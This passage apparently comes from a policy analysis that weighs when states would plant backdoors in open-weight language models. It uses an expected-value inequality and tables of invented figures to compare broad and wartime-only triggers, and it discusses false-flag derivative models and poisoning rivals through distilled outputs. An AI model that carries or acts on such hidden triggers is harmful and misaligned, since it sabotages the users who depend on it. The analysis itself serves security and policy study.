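A planted model has the clearest advantage on networks with no outside connection, where some armed forces, ministries and power plants keep their most sensitive computers. An intruder can't log in to these networks from abroad, and nobody on them uses a hosted app. But an organisation can bring in an open-weight model on a disk and run it there, which is one reason to choose open weights.

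A planted model can't steal data from such a network, though, and any flawed code it wrote would be of little use unless someone could reach the program. It could still give slanted advice or carry out sabotage, but it couldn't deliver intelligence from the targets that only a planted model would reach.

States have reached isolated networks in other ways. Stuxnet, a program that press reports attribute to the United States and Israel, spread on USB drives and damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Reports also mention a recruited engineer with access to the site. Such operations take years to prepare and reach one place at a time, whereas a backdoor triggered by a date could act in many places at once.

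The isolated networks China would most want to disrupt in a war, such as those of the American or Taiwanese armed forces, are among the least likely to run a Chinese model. A government that chooses Qwen for its own secure systems is more likely to be friendly to China or neutral.

Remler describes an indirect route, in which code that a model writes for a start-up today may end up with a defence contractor tomorrow. Banning a model from sensitive networks therefore doesn't keep out everything it has written. Remler uses this to answer the argument that running a model locally removes the most serious risks. The state couldn't control where the code went, though, and each company that adopted it might review or rewrite it.

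### The comparison in numbers

Under the inequality from the first section, planting a backdoor is worthwhile if p × V is greater than d × (M + b × R) + K. The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary. Suppose the state would lose M = 100 if the champion lost its foreign business and R = 50 if other states retaliated, the chance of blame after exposure is b = 0.5, and planting costs K = 1. The state's expected loss from an exposed backdoor is then 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 125.

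| Trigger | p | V | d | M | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, for everyday spying | 0.5 | 40 | 0.6 | 100 | 20 | 76 |
| Narrow, for use in a war | 0.2 | 300 | 0.1 | 100 | 60 | 13.5 |
| Broad, with no champion to lose | 0.5 | 40 | 0.6 | 5 | 20 | 19 |

The broad trigger has a high d because many people would meet it and the state would use it often. V is only 40 because intrusions and hosted apps already supply much of the same intelligence. Even if they supplied none of it and V were 100, the gain would be 50 and the loss 76. In this example, the threat to the champion is enough to rule out everyday spying through a backdoor.

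The narrow trigger is worthwhile because the state saves it for a war, when the stakes are high enough to satisfy the timing rule, and few people are likely to come across it before then. It stops being worthwhile when d × 125 + 1 exceeds 60, that is, when d is above about 0.47.

If the state has no champion to lose, the broad trigger comes out ahead by one unit. This case is rarer than it looks, because p and M usually rise and fall together. A developer with little foreign business tends to have few foreign users, which keeps p well below 0.5. Crypto AG was an exception, since it had many customers but mattered little to the CIA as a business. A modern equivalent might be a popular account that gives away modified copies of other companies' models and earns nothing from them.

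### How much depends on each number

The next table changes one input at a time, with M = 100 and the rest as they were, and gives the point at which each answer would change.

| Input | Broad trigger starts to pay | Narrow trigger stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance that the trigger delivers | Never | Below 0.045 |
| V, added value | Above 152 | Below 67.5 |
| d, chance of exposure | Below 0.15 | Above 0.47 |
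| M, market loss | Below 6.7 | Above 565 |
| R, cost of retaliation | Never | Above 980 |
| b, chance of blame | Never | Never |
| K, cost of planting | Never | Above 47.5 |

K is the best-supported estimate, because researchers have planted many backdoors cheaply. Keeping the secret costs more, but probably not enough to change either answer. For a Chinese model, b is probably higher than 0.5, because foreign governments are already suspicious. Raising b to 1 increases the cost of the narrow trigger only from 13.5 to 16.

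M and R are known only roughly. The combined loss can be very large, as it was for Huawei, but the same victim may hardly retaliate when China has something it needs, as happened after Salt Typhoon. No published figure shows how much the Chinese state would pay to keep Alibaba's or Moonshot's foreign customers.

The remaining three inputs, p, V and d, are guesses, and they largely decide the answer for the narrow trigger. In the earlier invented example, one organisation of interest had a 2.5% chance of being compromised by a trigger that someone had to send. The state would then need about nine such organisations for a 20% chance of compromising at least one, since 1 − 0.975^9 is 0.20. This assumes the nine chances are independent, which they may not be. If the state wanted one particular ministry, p would be 0.025, the gain would be 7.5 and the narrow trigger would lose money.

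V depends on how likely a war is. A value of 300 could mean a 10% chance of a war in which the trigger would be worth 3,000. If the chance is below about 2.3%, V falls under 67.5 and planting is no longer worthwhile.

The chance of exposure is just as uncertain. If the state has to plant the trigger in ten successive releases, each with the 5% chance of exposure assumed earlier, the overall chance of exposure, d, is about 0.4 and K rises to 10. The cost is then 0.4 × 125 + 10, or 60, which cancels the whole gain. The calculation also leaves out blowback.

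### The United States

The United States has less to gain and more to lose from a backdoor than China does. The NSA was already getting data from American internet companies in Snowden's time, and foreigners now also send their questions to American AI companies, so V is lower for everyday spying. M is higher because the American AI industry is larger and because proof of a backdoor in an open American model would also make customers doubt closed American models. R may be lower, since few countries can hurt the United States as much as it hurt Huawei.

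Suppose M = 200 and R = 25, with b and K unchanged. A broad trigger with V = 20 gains 10 and costs 0.6 × 212.5 + 1, or 128.5. A narrow wartime trigger would probably miss its target, because the armed forces America would be fighting are unlikely to run American models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Meta's open Llama model, so p isn't zero, but Chinese open models are now better and the Chinese military has little reason to use American ones. If p = 0.02, the narrow trigger gains 6 and costs 22.

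Poisoning Chinese models would get the United States closer to the targets it wants. Remler reports that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, so an American company that cooperated with its government could in principle put poisoned examples in its answers to suspected copiers. The examples would probably have to be visible in the text, because the method Banerjee and Aarne describe for passing on hidden traits through innocent-looking data works only if both models started from the same base model. A developer that suspected poisoning could therefore search the answers for it. If anyone proved that an American company had done this, its honest customers would have reason to worry too, so the calculation would have to include M again.

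American agencies have taken commercial risks before, with Dual EC for example, so an unfavourable calculation might not stop them.

### A small state

A small state usually has no national champion, so it avoids the largest loss. It also has fewer ways to spy, so V may be higher. But hardly anyone abroad runs its models, so p is low. If p = 0.01, V = 100, d = 0.1, M = 5 and b × R = 25, the gain is 1 and the loss is 4. A better model would raise p, but building one would cost far more than buying hacking services from companies like i-Soon.

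A small state could instead publish a modified copy of somebody else's model under a false name. Fine-tuning costs little, and suspicion would fall first on the original developer or the anonymous account. With p = 0.05, V = 100, d = 0.3, M = 0, R = 50 and b = 0.1, the gain is 5 and the cost is 0.3 × 5 + 1, or 2.5. Planting is worthwhile as long as V stays above 50. The result depends most on p, which could be lower because hardly anyone downloads a typical derivative. With p at 0.02, the gain would be 2, and planting would no longer be worthwhile.
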